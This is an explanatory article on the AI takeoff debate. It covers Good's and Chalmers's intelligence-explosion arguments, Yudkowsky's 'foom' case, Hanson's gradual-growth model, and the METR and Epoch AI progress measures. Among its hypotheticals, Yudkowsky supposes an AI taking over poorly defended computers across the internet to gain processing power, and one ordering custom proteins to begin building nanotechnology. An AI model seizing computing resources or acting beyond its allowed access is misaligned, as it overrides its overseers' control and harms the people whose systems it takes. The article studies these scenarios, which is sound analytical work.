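# Foom or gradual progress: the AI takeoff debate and how its predictions have fared

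## What the takeoff debate is about

In artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one yet. Among those who expect one, some think a single system will improve itself and leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written on the subject since the 1990s, calls this "foom". Others expect growth that many firms share and that economists could follow from year to year.

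### Good's argument

The idea predates the word. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, described how this could happen in 1959 and named the process an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

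Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He favored building such a machine early, and opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on it.

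In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument step by step. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than they are. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed this first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

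Intelligence can rise with every generation without exploding, though. If the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total keeps rising but never gets more than 20 points above its start. The argument doesn't establish whether gains grow or shrink from one generation to the next, or how long each generation takes, and much of the later debate is about these two questions.

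Chalmers distinguishes Good's idea, in which machines get cleverer, from a "speed explosion", in which they get faster. Either could happen without the other. Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky did in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years their designers work, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would take place within four years. As Chalmers says, physical limits would stop the process long before that, but perhaps only at speeds far beyond the human brain's.

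Recursive self-improvement is the general name for the loop in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. That narrower definition makes self-improvement all-or-nothing, while the wider one allows for degrees and already applies in a small way when a programmer lets a model write some of the training code. The wider definition suits the takeoff debate better because the two sides disagree about the progression from a little AI help to full autonomy.

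### Four questions inside one word

An older LessWrong Wiki definition of the intelligence explosion describes a single AI that improves its own algorithms and computing structures and goes abruptly from near-human ability to superintelligence. This definition combines four claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

One question is whether takeoff would take hours, years or decades. The answer depends on the starting point, which is why *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts Yudkowsky's original range at anything from a few hours to a few years.

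A discontinuity is a jump worth many years of progress at the previous rate. If a measure of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year, a new system that adds 100 points overnight is a ten-year discontinuity. If the measure instead starts rising by 20 points a year, progress has accelerated without a discontinuity.

The debate is also about locality, meaning whether the gains stay in one project or spread over many firms that trade with and copy one another. Locality is separate from speed, since a whole industry could take off together within a year, or a single project could pull ahead slowly over twenty. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky's paper on the returns a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself, discusses locality in a separate section.

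The last question is what drives progress. Candidates include a few deep insights, a slow accumulation of knowledge and data, more computing power, and more research labor, which AI systems might come to supply themselves. The answer matters for the other three questions, because one laboratory can keep an insight secret and use it within days, whereas new chips come from factories that take years to build and sell to more than one customer. These are only tendencies, since insights leak and a rich firm can buy most of the chips.

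People most often confuse speed with continuity. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper reporting improvement on a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same in both years, and the AI's progress is a straight line on a logarithmic graph. So progress can be continuous and still take AI from "not very useful" to "beyond any human" in twelve months.

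Yudkowsky brings up cases like this example because people living through those years would have no graph of effective IQ. They would have benchmark scores, sales figures and their own impressions, some of which may stay flat for years and then jump. Whether progress counts as continuous therefore depends on the measure, and a claim of continuity means little unless its author specifies which measure they are using.

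### When AI arrives and how it takes off

When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question from what will happen afterwards. Chalmers's version of the argument has a premise for each stage: human-level AI will come "before long" (within centuries), AI above the human level "soon after" that (within decades), and superintelligence "soon after" that (again within decades).

His own views in 2010 combined a late date for human-level AI with a fairly quick takeoff. He said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it not unreasonable to expect the later steps within years of its arrival. It is just as coherent to expect an early date and a slow takeoff.

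Failed predictions of when advanced AI would arrive are therefore little evidence about how fast things would move once it existed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Neither had happened by those dates. This counts against their forecasts of arrival and against the computer hardware trends that Yudkowsky had extrapolated. Likewise, AI arriving earlier than most people expected is not in itself evidence for foom.

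People care about the shape of takeoff because it affects what they can usefully do beforehand. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a gradual takeoff in which people can test weaker systems first, governments notice in time, and the result depends on competition among many actors. In a sudden takeoff, safety methods have to be ready before the system exists, and whoever builds it first may control everything that follows. A gradual takeoff is not necessarily safer. One commenter quoted in the essay found it potentially more frightening, because the situation would keep changing while people tried to plan for it.

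### The debate in dates

- 2008: Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the matter on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky arguing for a sudden takeoff and Hanson for a gradual one on the pattern of the Industrial Revolution.
- 2018: Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, restated the gradual case in the essay *Takeoff Speeds*, whose test is that world output will double over some four-year span before it first doubles within a single year.
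- 2021: Yudkowsky and Christiano argued directly late in the year and looked for a near-term prediction on which they differed, which they found some months later in a bet on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- 2023 to 2026: Economists and AI researchers built growth models in which AI does part of the research, and asked under what conditions the feedback would sustain itself.
- November 2026: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside group's estimate, from a laboratory's internal data and staff interviews, of a quantity for which the public had relied mainly on the companies.

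### Two yardsticks

Testing claims about speed and continuity requires a measure that works over many years. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, stop being useful sooner than that. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to get nearly everything on a benchmark right within one to three years. After that, good models and better ones score about the same, so researchers write a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Two measures avoid this problem.

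METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised the time horizon, which compares tasks of very different difficulty by how long each takes a skilled human. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay on the site Second Thoughts, describes how METR originally built the measure from three collections of tasks, mostly from software work. The easiest collection has 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest has research problems on which most experts make progress if they have eight hours. METR gave the tasks to each model and calculated its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

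A horizon of one hour means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model may finish such tasks in minutes, but it is not reliable at them. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is far shorter. For one model, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an 80% figure less than a tenth of the 50% figure.

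The usual measure of pace is the time the horizon takes to double, for example from one hour to two or from two to four. A doubling time of seven months means the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised estimates. A doubling time of four months means it grows eightfold. A constant doubling time gives a straight line on a logarithmic graph, as with the imaginary IQ above. An accelerating takeoff would shorten the doubling time, and a discontinuity would put one model many doublings above the line.

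The time horizon leaves out much of what people do at work. The Second Thoughts essay points out that the tasks are tidy and self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that they rarely involve dealing with other people. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. This matters especially for takeoff because the feedback loop depends on research. The estimate is also least reliable for the longest tasks, because there are so few of them that a handful of successes can move it by hours.

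The other yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, comes from the research organization Epoch AI. It gives each model one score, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. A model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. Each half of that definition leans on the other, so Epoch estimates both at once. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the curve that connects them, which one can write as:

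score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.2, a model at 130 scores about 12%, a model at 140 scores 50% and a model at 150 scores 88%. Capability rises by two equal steps, but someone watching only this benchmark would see models go from mostly failing to mostly passing. With a steeper slope, the same rise would look like a sudden jump.

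Epoch AI set the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). A score therefore has meaning only in relation to other scores, and a model at 150 is not "twice as capable" as one at 75. Differences between scores can be compared. According to Epoch AI, the step from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as the step from 140 to 150. Steady progress on ECI is thus a constant number of points per year, and an acceleration is a rise in that number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting such accelerations among its uses and names the automation of AI research as one hypothesized cause. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI.

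ECI covers only what its benchmarks cover and reduces that to a single number, so a model that is excellent at programming and poor at everything else may get the same score as a model with more even abilities. Its points are equally spaced because of the S-shaped curve Epoch chose, and no independent measurement of intelligence supports that spacing. An upward bend in ECI, or in the time horizon, also looks the same whether a laboratory bought more chips, hired more researchers or used its own models to do part of the research. To distinguish these causes, METR needed Anthropic's internal records. These include headcount, training compute and staff surveys, according to the list Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

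## Yudkowsky's case for a local intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky set out the case for foom in blog posts in late 2008, many of them replies to Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprinted both men's posts and later material. In it, Yudkowsky defines foom as a "fast, local increase in capability" that within weeks or hours produces an AI far smarter than anything else around. Such an AI could soon develop technology that would take people decades. His example is molecular nanotechnology, which the AI might begin developing by ordering custom proteins online from laboratories that deliver within seventy-two hours.

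Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". He later loosened the timescale, allowing in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that getting from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take seconds, days, months or years. He still expected the process to sustain itself and one system to pull away from the rest.

### Cascades, insight and recursion

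The argument starts from the observation that steady effort can produce unsteady results. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes a cascade as one development opening the way to the next. Farming made trade regular, regular trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. History could speed up without anyone trying harder. Yudkowsky thinks something similar happened in human evolution, where better modeling of other individuals may have led to language, and language to politics.

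An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. AI programmers with an insight into intelligence could suddenly gain a large advantage over those without it.

A cycle is a process whose output becomes its input on the next round, and recursive self-improvement is a special case. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is like any other programming job, except that the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, so it can install the new one and start the next job with a better memory.

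### How this differs from compound interest

Yudkowsky illustrates the change with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, y = m·t, reaching $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with it, those bonds pay interest too, so the growth rate is proportional to the total, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially.

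That is still ordinary compound growth, which people have long had because knowledge helps them find more knowledge. Critics told Yudkowsky that humanity was therefore already improving itself recursively. He answered that inventing science does not rewire anyone's neurons. Human brains stayed roughly constant for about ten thousand years while knowledge, tools and population compounded. In the bond example, the interest rate m likewise stays constant while the balance grows. An AI that redesigned its own thinking could raise both.

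One can write this as dy/dt = m·y^p. When p is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When p is 1.5, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, and growth runs away as in the speed explosion described earlier. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before. Yudkowsky did not think any such equation could describe a real self-improving AI, but he concluded that self-improvement should either run out quickly or explode. He thought only an improbably exact law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow.

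Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that stalled. A compiler that optimizes its own code gets one boost in speed, perhaps 50%, and then cannot make itself any faster. EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb, found some useful changes and then stopped finding them.

The dichotomy does not follow from the mathematics, however. If p is 0.5, a system keeps improving forever, and if p is 1, it could double every hour or every thirty years. When a reader questioned his confidence, Yudkowsky replied that the speeds people could manage are a narrow band among all the possible ones, so an AI would probably miss it. The reader pointed out that human researchers do the work until the AI can take over, and that the AI would depend on the human economy for a while afterward. The process therefore starts at a manageable speed, and Yudkowsky needs to explain why it would soon exceed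 that speed.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how an intelligence explosion might happen. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite, at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one.

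As *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* recounts, the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. After each step, the radiation rose and leveled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later, by which time it had risen about 16,000-fold.

At that point k was 1.0006, which turns a thousand neutrons into about 400,000 after ten thousand generations. If k had been about 0.12 percent lower, at 0.9994, the thousand would have dwindled to two or three.

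Fermi had minutes to react because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the decay of fission products. For the prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until the delayed ones arrived. Yudkowsky calculates that if that figure had been 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, chip factories correspond to delayed neutrons. An AI that needed new factories for each improvement would have to wait years. Rewriting code or renting more computers would bring gains much sooner, and small gains that compound quickly can add up to more than a large gain that takes longer. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that grows 0.1% in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year.

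He calls the case where k is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". If the gain from work is only its base-10 logarithm, for example, a million units of work produce a gain of 6, and adding those 6 units to the next round raises the gain to only 6.000003. With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. Foom requires k well above 1 and quick returns.

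Fermi's pile shows that a smooth change in inputs can produce an abrupt change in results. It is not evidence that AI has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. Neutrons repeat the same reaction, whereas a programmer has to invent a new improvement each time. One reader of the 2008 post also objected that Fermi had a precise theory, which let him calculate that the pile would go critical between layers 56 and 57. Nobody can calculate k for an AI, where k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

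### What human evolution is supposed to show

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is the step from ape to human. People have been to the Moon, though by his figures they share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about four times as large, with much the same anatomy.

In 2013 he restated this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself, and whether it can keep going. He uses human evolution as evidence because natural selection is blind and, he argues, worked in much the same way throughout. If better brains became much harder to find as brains improved, the later steps should have taken much longer. But he puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. He concedes that these fossil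 markers are arbitrary and that the mental progress between them is hard to quantify.

His second line of evidence is brain size. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, more efficient brain designs should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Instead brains grew, which suggests that each improvement in design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

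Yudkowsky argues that if blind natural selection could improve intelligence at a steady or slightly rising rate, a designer that got smarter with every improvement should progress faster and faster. He sees no reason why further gains should get harder just above the human level, since nothing in particular would have made evolution stop near the best possible design.

A serious objection is that evolution selects for reproduction rather than general intelligence, and armor or a good immune system may help most animals reproduce more than abstract thought would. If selection strongly favored intelligence only in the human line, the leap may reflect that change in selection. AI developers have been trying to build capable systems all along, so they should not expect a similar leap from the same cause.

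Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably became much stronger, but argues that this could not have made up for steeply diminishing returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each new improvement to the brain had raised fitness much less than the last, evolution would have become extremely slow.

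This is a reasonable defense of the claim about returns, but it supports the claim about suddenness less well. Stronger selection would explain why human abilities grew so fast even if each improvement was worth no more than earlier ones, and Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility.

Another difficulty is that a good part of the gap between people and chimpanzees may come from culture. Humans talk, write and live in large numbers, so one person's discovery helps millions of others. If this explains much of the gap, an AI with a better brain would gain much less over humans than humans gained over apes, because a species can start accumulating knowledge only once.

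Yudkowsky answers that culture needed the better brain. Even chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from one head to another would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubts that people have collected most of the gains from sharing knowledge, because the printing press brought large gains long after writing did, and AI systems could copy themselves and pass on complete skills. But he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. His reply allows for a leap beyond humans but doesn't show how large it would be.

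### Why one project, and why so little warning

Large returns can spread beyond the place that produced them. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead because its knowledge spreads to others. At the time, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors, however, did pull away from chimpanzees, because their useful genes never reached the chimpanzee population.

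He expected AI to resemble the second case. Projects would keep their research secret, and their systems would differ so much that an improvement to one would be hard to use in another. A seven-day lead could become impossible to close if the leader's abilities rose sharply during that week. He relied most on the size of the returns. If a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would make the same discovery in time. In his argument, locality therefore results largely from speed, and slower growth would leave more time for improvements to spread.

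In his volume with Hanson, Yudkowsky compares a new AI to a baby, which would stall almost immediately if it had to improve itself. Human researchers drive its development at this stage, so progress looks like progress in any other field. The important threshold is the point at which the system can sustain a chain of improvements, and Yudkowsky considers the ability to do AI theory a watershed. More hardware might also push an AI past this threshold. He imagines one that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has in mind, until it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gains far more processing power.

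Yudkowsky argued that people might also misjudge how close they were to superintelligence. They are used to a scale of intelligence that runs from "village idiot" to Einstein, so an AI that has climbed from the level of a lizard toward that of a mouse still seems stuck at the bottom. But in 2013 he said he was greatly uncertain what signs of competence an AI would show on its way to superintelligence, or how its builders would react.

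This makes the central claim hard to test early, because he expected years of steady, human-driven progress first. The region between stalling and exploding offers a better test. He thought this region could be narrow and that a system in it would be moving toward foom. If AI systems did a growing share of AI research for many years while progress remained easy to follow, that would be evidence against his view.

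Some of Yudkowsky's supporting claims are easier to check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, says he expected that AI projects would rarely be able to use one another's improvements and that algorithms would matter far more than computing power. He also guessed, with "no real numbers behind it", that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind. According to the review, Hanson's predictions about sharing and computing power were better.

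### Byrnes's version for the age of language models

Language models came from large organizations with enormous amounts of computing power, not from a small team's sudden breakthrough. Byrnes (2025) nevertheless takes up the old scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*, summarizing it as a "brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team uses very little computing power to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

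Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, now studies how human brains work in order to make future AI safe. He does not think language models are the final design and, according to the announcement of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025), expects them to plateau. He thinks someone may still find a simpler algorithm that learns and reasons more like a brain. The years of gradual, expensive progress in language models would then be a poor guide to what happens next, because the new algorithm would be a different kind of system.

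This argument keeps a small-team takeoff possible despite the recent record, but it depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, so progress in language models can neither confirm nor rule out an abrupt takeoff. The predicted plateau in language models is easier to test. If the models instead keep improving until they do most AI research themselves, they may find Byrnes's algorithm before a small team does. The discovery would then probably happen inside a company that already had large computing clusters, in a world with other powerful AI systems, and the small team would have lost much of its advantage.

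## Hanson's case for gradual, distributed growth

In 2008 Robin Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments in history would matter as much. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In posts the two later reprinted, Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

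Hanson thought the world economy might start doubling in a week to a month, compared with about 15 years now, even though people call his view gradual. He expected much of the world to speed up together, with many firms sharing in the growth.

### UberTool

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. For example, better chip-design software could lead to faster chips, which would let engineers write better design software. When such loops are short and each tool helps the next a lot, the tools can improve very quickly. UberTool plans to sell a few minor patents and keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

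UberTool's loop is the same as Yudkowsky's cycle, except that engineers do the work. Hanson accepted that such loops exist and contribute to growth, but he thought they usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had caused a large, lasting change in the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. His team did so for years, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start on what Hanson called the most powerful invention of the century. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

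Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he could have seen modern software. A useful tool needs a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought the same of minds, which is why he admired Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand.

Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a computer mouse to a self-improving AI. He thought Engelbart's feedback loop was weak because the team's inventions did too little to make the team better at inventing. A mouse helps an engineer edit a design, but the engineer still has to come up with the design. Engelbart's story shows that self-improvement can stall when the tools help with only part of the work, but it is weaker evidence about a loop in which AI generates most of the ideas.

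### Why leads stay small

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They are smaller when competitors can see what the leader is doing, when shared standards let them copy the leader, and when the leader has to buy from other firms, which then share in its gains.

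He thought these conditions explained why some past winners gained much larger leads than others. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, and humans gained a huge lead over chimpanzees. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads over their neighbors, because a hunter could watch a farmer plant seeds and a foreign manufacturer could buy a British machine, while a chimpanzee had no way to copy a human brain.

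Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added that competitors would vary more if their designs were very different or if their output quickly became their input. He expected both to be true of AI projects.

Economists find large, lasting differences in productivity between firms that make almost the same product, so know-how evidently spreads less freely than Hanson's argument might suggest. But his argument doesn't require it to spread perfectly. Even the most productive car maker buys steel, hires workers its rivals trained, and makes up a tiny part of the world economy.

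### Three growth modes and a possible fourth

Hanson's forecast of a much faster economy comes from a model of growth since two million B.C. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted the history of world output with three modes: hunting, farming and industry. In each mode the economy grows at a steady rate until a faster mode takes over. He estimated these doubling times:

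| Mode | Time for world output to double | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144-fold |

If the next mode brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days (industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, divided by 246 and by 144). Hanson concluded that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

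Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would begin from how much the economy grew in each previous one. Output rose by a factor of a few hundred each time, which takes about eight doublings. At 15 years per doubling, that is 120 years, and industry began about 200 years ago. Hanson therefore wrote in 2008 that the world was "perhaps overdue" for a new mode.

The forecast depends heavily on its inputs. The 6.3-year doubling time for the current economy comes from fitting the model, but elsewhere Hanson used 15 years. With 15 years, the speedup from farming to industry is only about 61-fold, and the next mode would double output every three weeks to three months. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson gave a range of one month to four years and said the change might come within 50 years. Four days earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he had used a different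 model, based on how much people invest, and estimated that a switch to fast growth was about a century and a half away.

There are also only two past transitions to learn from, and the early figures are rough. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long span. He relied mainly on figures from the economist Brad De Long, who had derived the older ones from population estimates. The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that growth has been accelerating continuously, without separate modes. If so, there would be no typical jump from which to calculate the next one. Hanson himself saw a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

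If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. An objection to foom based only on its speed would therefore apply to Hanson's forecast too.

### Brain emulations first

Hanson thought the new mode would probably begin with whole-brain emulation. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer, and the model could then talk and work as the original person would. In 2008 he estimated that this was two to six decades away. He expected hand-coded AI to take longer, because most veteran AI researchers thought success was many decades off.

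In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups try to build a brain emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one produces a sane, cooperative emulation, which at first costs far more to run than a human worker. Its makers then look for shortcuts and soon make it hundreds or thousands of times cheaper, but further savings become harder to find.

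When an emulation costs less than the wages in some profession, a firm starts selling the emulation's labor. Regulators and customers may need months or years to accept it. After that, emulations that think faster than people help design better chips and emulations. Firms can copy a trained emulation as soon as they have another computer, so economic growth no longer depends on how long people take to grow up and go to school.

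Hanson thought the leading project could hardly be much more than a year ahead, because there are few ways to emulate a brain and news would leak. Its owners might earn trillions, and the leading country might dominate the world as Britain once did. He expected the leader to spend that year cutting costs and finding customers. A year would be an enormous lead in an economy that doubles every month, but growth that fast would come after competitors had caught up.

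Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, thought a leader could avoid this by scanning a few loyal experts and running millions of copies of them, all with the same aims. The copies could improve the technology quickly and in secret, perhaps under a government that had taken over the firm. Hanson replied that firms seeking profit would pick people for their earning power, and that even twins fight and political movements split into factions. He conceded that a Stalin with enough money might run such a project. His reply gives reason to doubt that the workforce would be perfectly united, but a project needs only enough loyalty to keep its secrets for a year or so, and people have kept secrets that long before.

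Yudkowsky thought that emulations alone would bring the same kind of progress, only faster, because they would still be human minds. But he argued that anyone who could make them a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would also know enough to make them smarter. Emulation could then lead to the kind of self-improvement that Hanson doubted.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but language models already do paid work. This is evidence against the order in which Hanson expected the two technologies to arrive, although his argument about leaks and trade would apply to language models too.

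### Familiar concepts or new ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to think about something that has never happened. Hanson spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, but in this debate he relied most on the economics of growth. He pointed out that people describe the same object differently for different purposes. A hammer's weight matters to someone carrying it, while its color matters to someone hanging it on a wall. For a system that grows by improving itself, he preferred economists' concepts for innovation, because thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases over decades. Yudkowsky had developed many of his own concepts, which few others had used.

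Yudkowsky distinguished ordinary inventions from those that improve the process of invention itself, such as writing and science. Hanson took this to mean that growth should have sped up most after inventions of the second kind, and he checked this against history. But although writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, few people could write then, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking appeared in many places long before industry did. Hanson thought that farming came from slowly accumulated knowledge about plants and animals, and that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large, dense economy could support.

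Yudkowsky said Hanson was reading too much into his theory, and that he hadn't thought of farming at all when he listed the major innovations. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect the next such invention to cause a speedup if earlier ones hadn't caused the past speedups.

Yudkowsky's main reply built on his point that human brains have changed little since the invention of farming. He argued that human engineers produced Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, so the trend is a poor guide to what would happen if minds a million times faster took over their work. He also objected that Hanson's forecast didn't depend on what the next big innovation was. Yudkowsky guessed that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might shorten the economy's doubling time to seven years, while a self-improving AI might cut it to far less than a month. Hanson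 answered that his estimate was for the next big innovation, whatever it turned out to be, and that its speed could well depend on the cause.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason to distrust Hanson's growth rates. It is a weaker argument against his claim that growth would be widely shared, because even a much smarter system may have to buy chips, and its rivals may be able to copy it. But Hanson counted the origin of humans among the past transitions, and in that one brains did change a great deal and a single lineage outpaced all the others.

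### How Hanson's view has changed

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought most innovation consists of many small things, and pointed out that in every academic field, a few papers account for only a small share of citations. He also thought the AI boom of the time looked like earlier ones.

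Hanson's main objection to foom was the same in 2023. He told the writer Richard Hanania that the world already has "superintelligences" in the form of firms, and that these improve only slowly, according to the summary of *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023). In an essay from that April, quoted in *Linkpost What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he breaks the foom scenario into several assumptions. An AI has to find a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier one. The method has to work on a very wide range of tasks and keep working through many orders of magnitude of improvement. The AI also has to become an agent with its own goals. Each further assumption makes the scenario less likely, though some may go together. For instance, a method that works on many tasks might also keep working as the AI improves.

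Hanson's forecast for the economy became more cautious. In 2008 he expected the next transition to take a few years at most, and thought it would be substantially overdue if it hadn't happened within a century. In the restatement that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expects it sometime in the next few centuries. It would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He argued that a decade would give people time to find problems through ordinary testing. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that past trends are a useful correction when people are known to be too optimistic about their own plans, but don't set a general limit on what can happen.

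Hanson now also takes seriously the possibility that growth will stop first. His post *This Too Shall Pass* compares the history of the world as a whole with that of individual civilizations. World output has grown for a very long time, and the worst documented setback, the Black Death, killed about 16% of the world's people. But ten past civilizations, including Rome and the Maya, declined by a median of more than 80% over about two and a half centuries. If the whole world now counts as one civilization, the same could happen to it. The two histories lead to opposite forecasts, and Hanson's method doesn't settle which is right.

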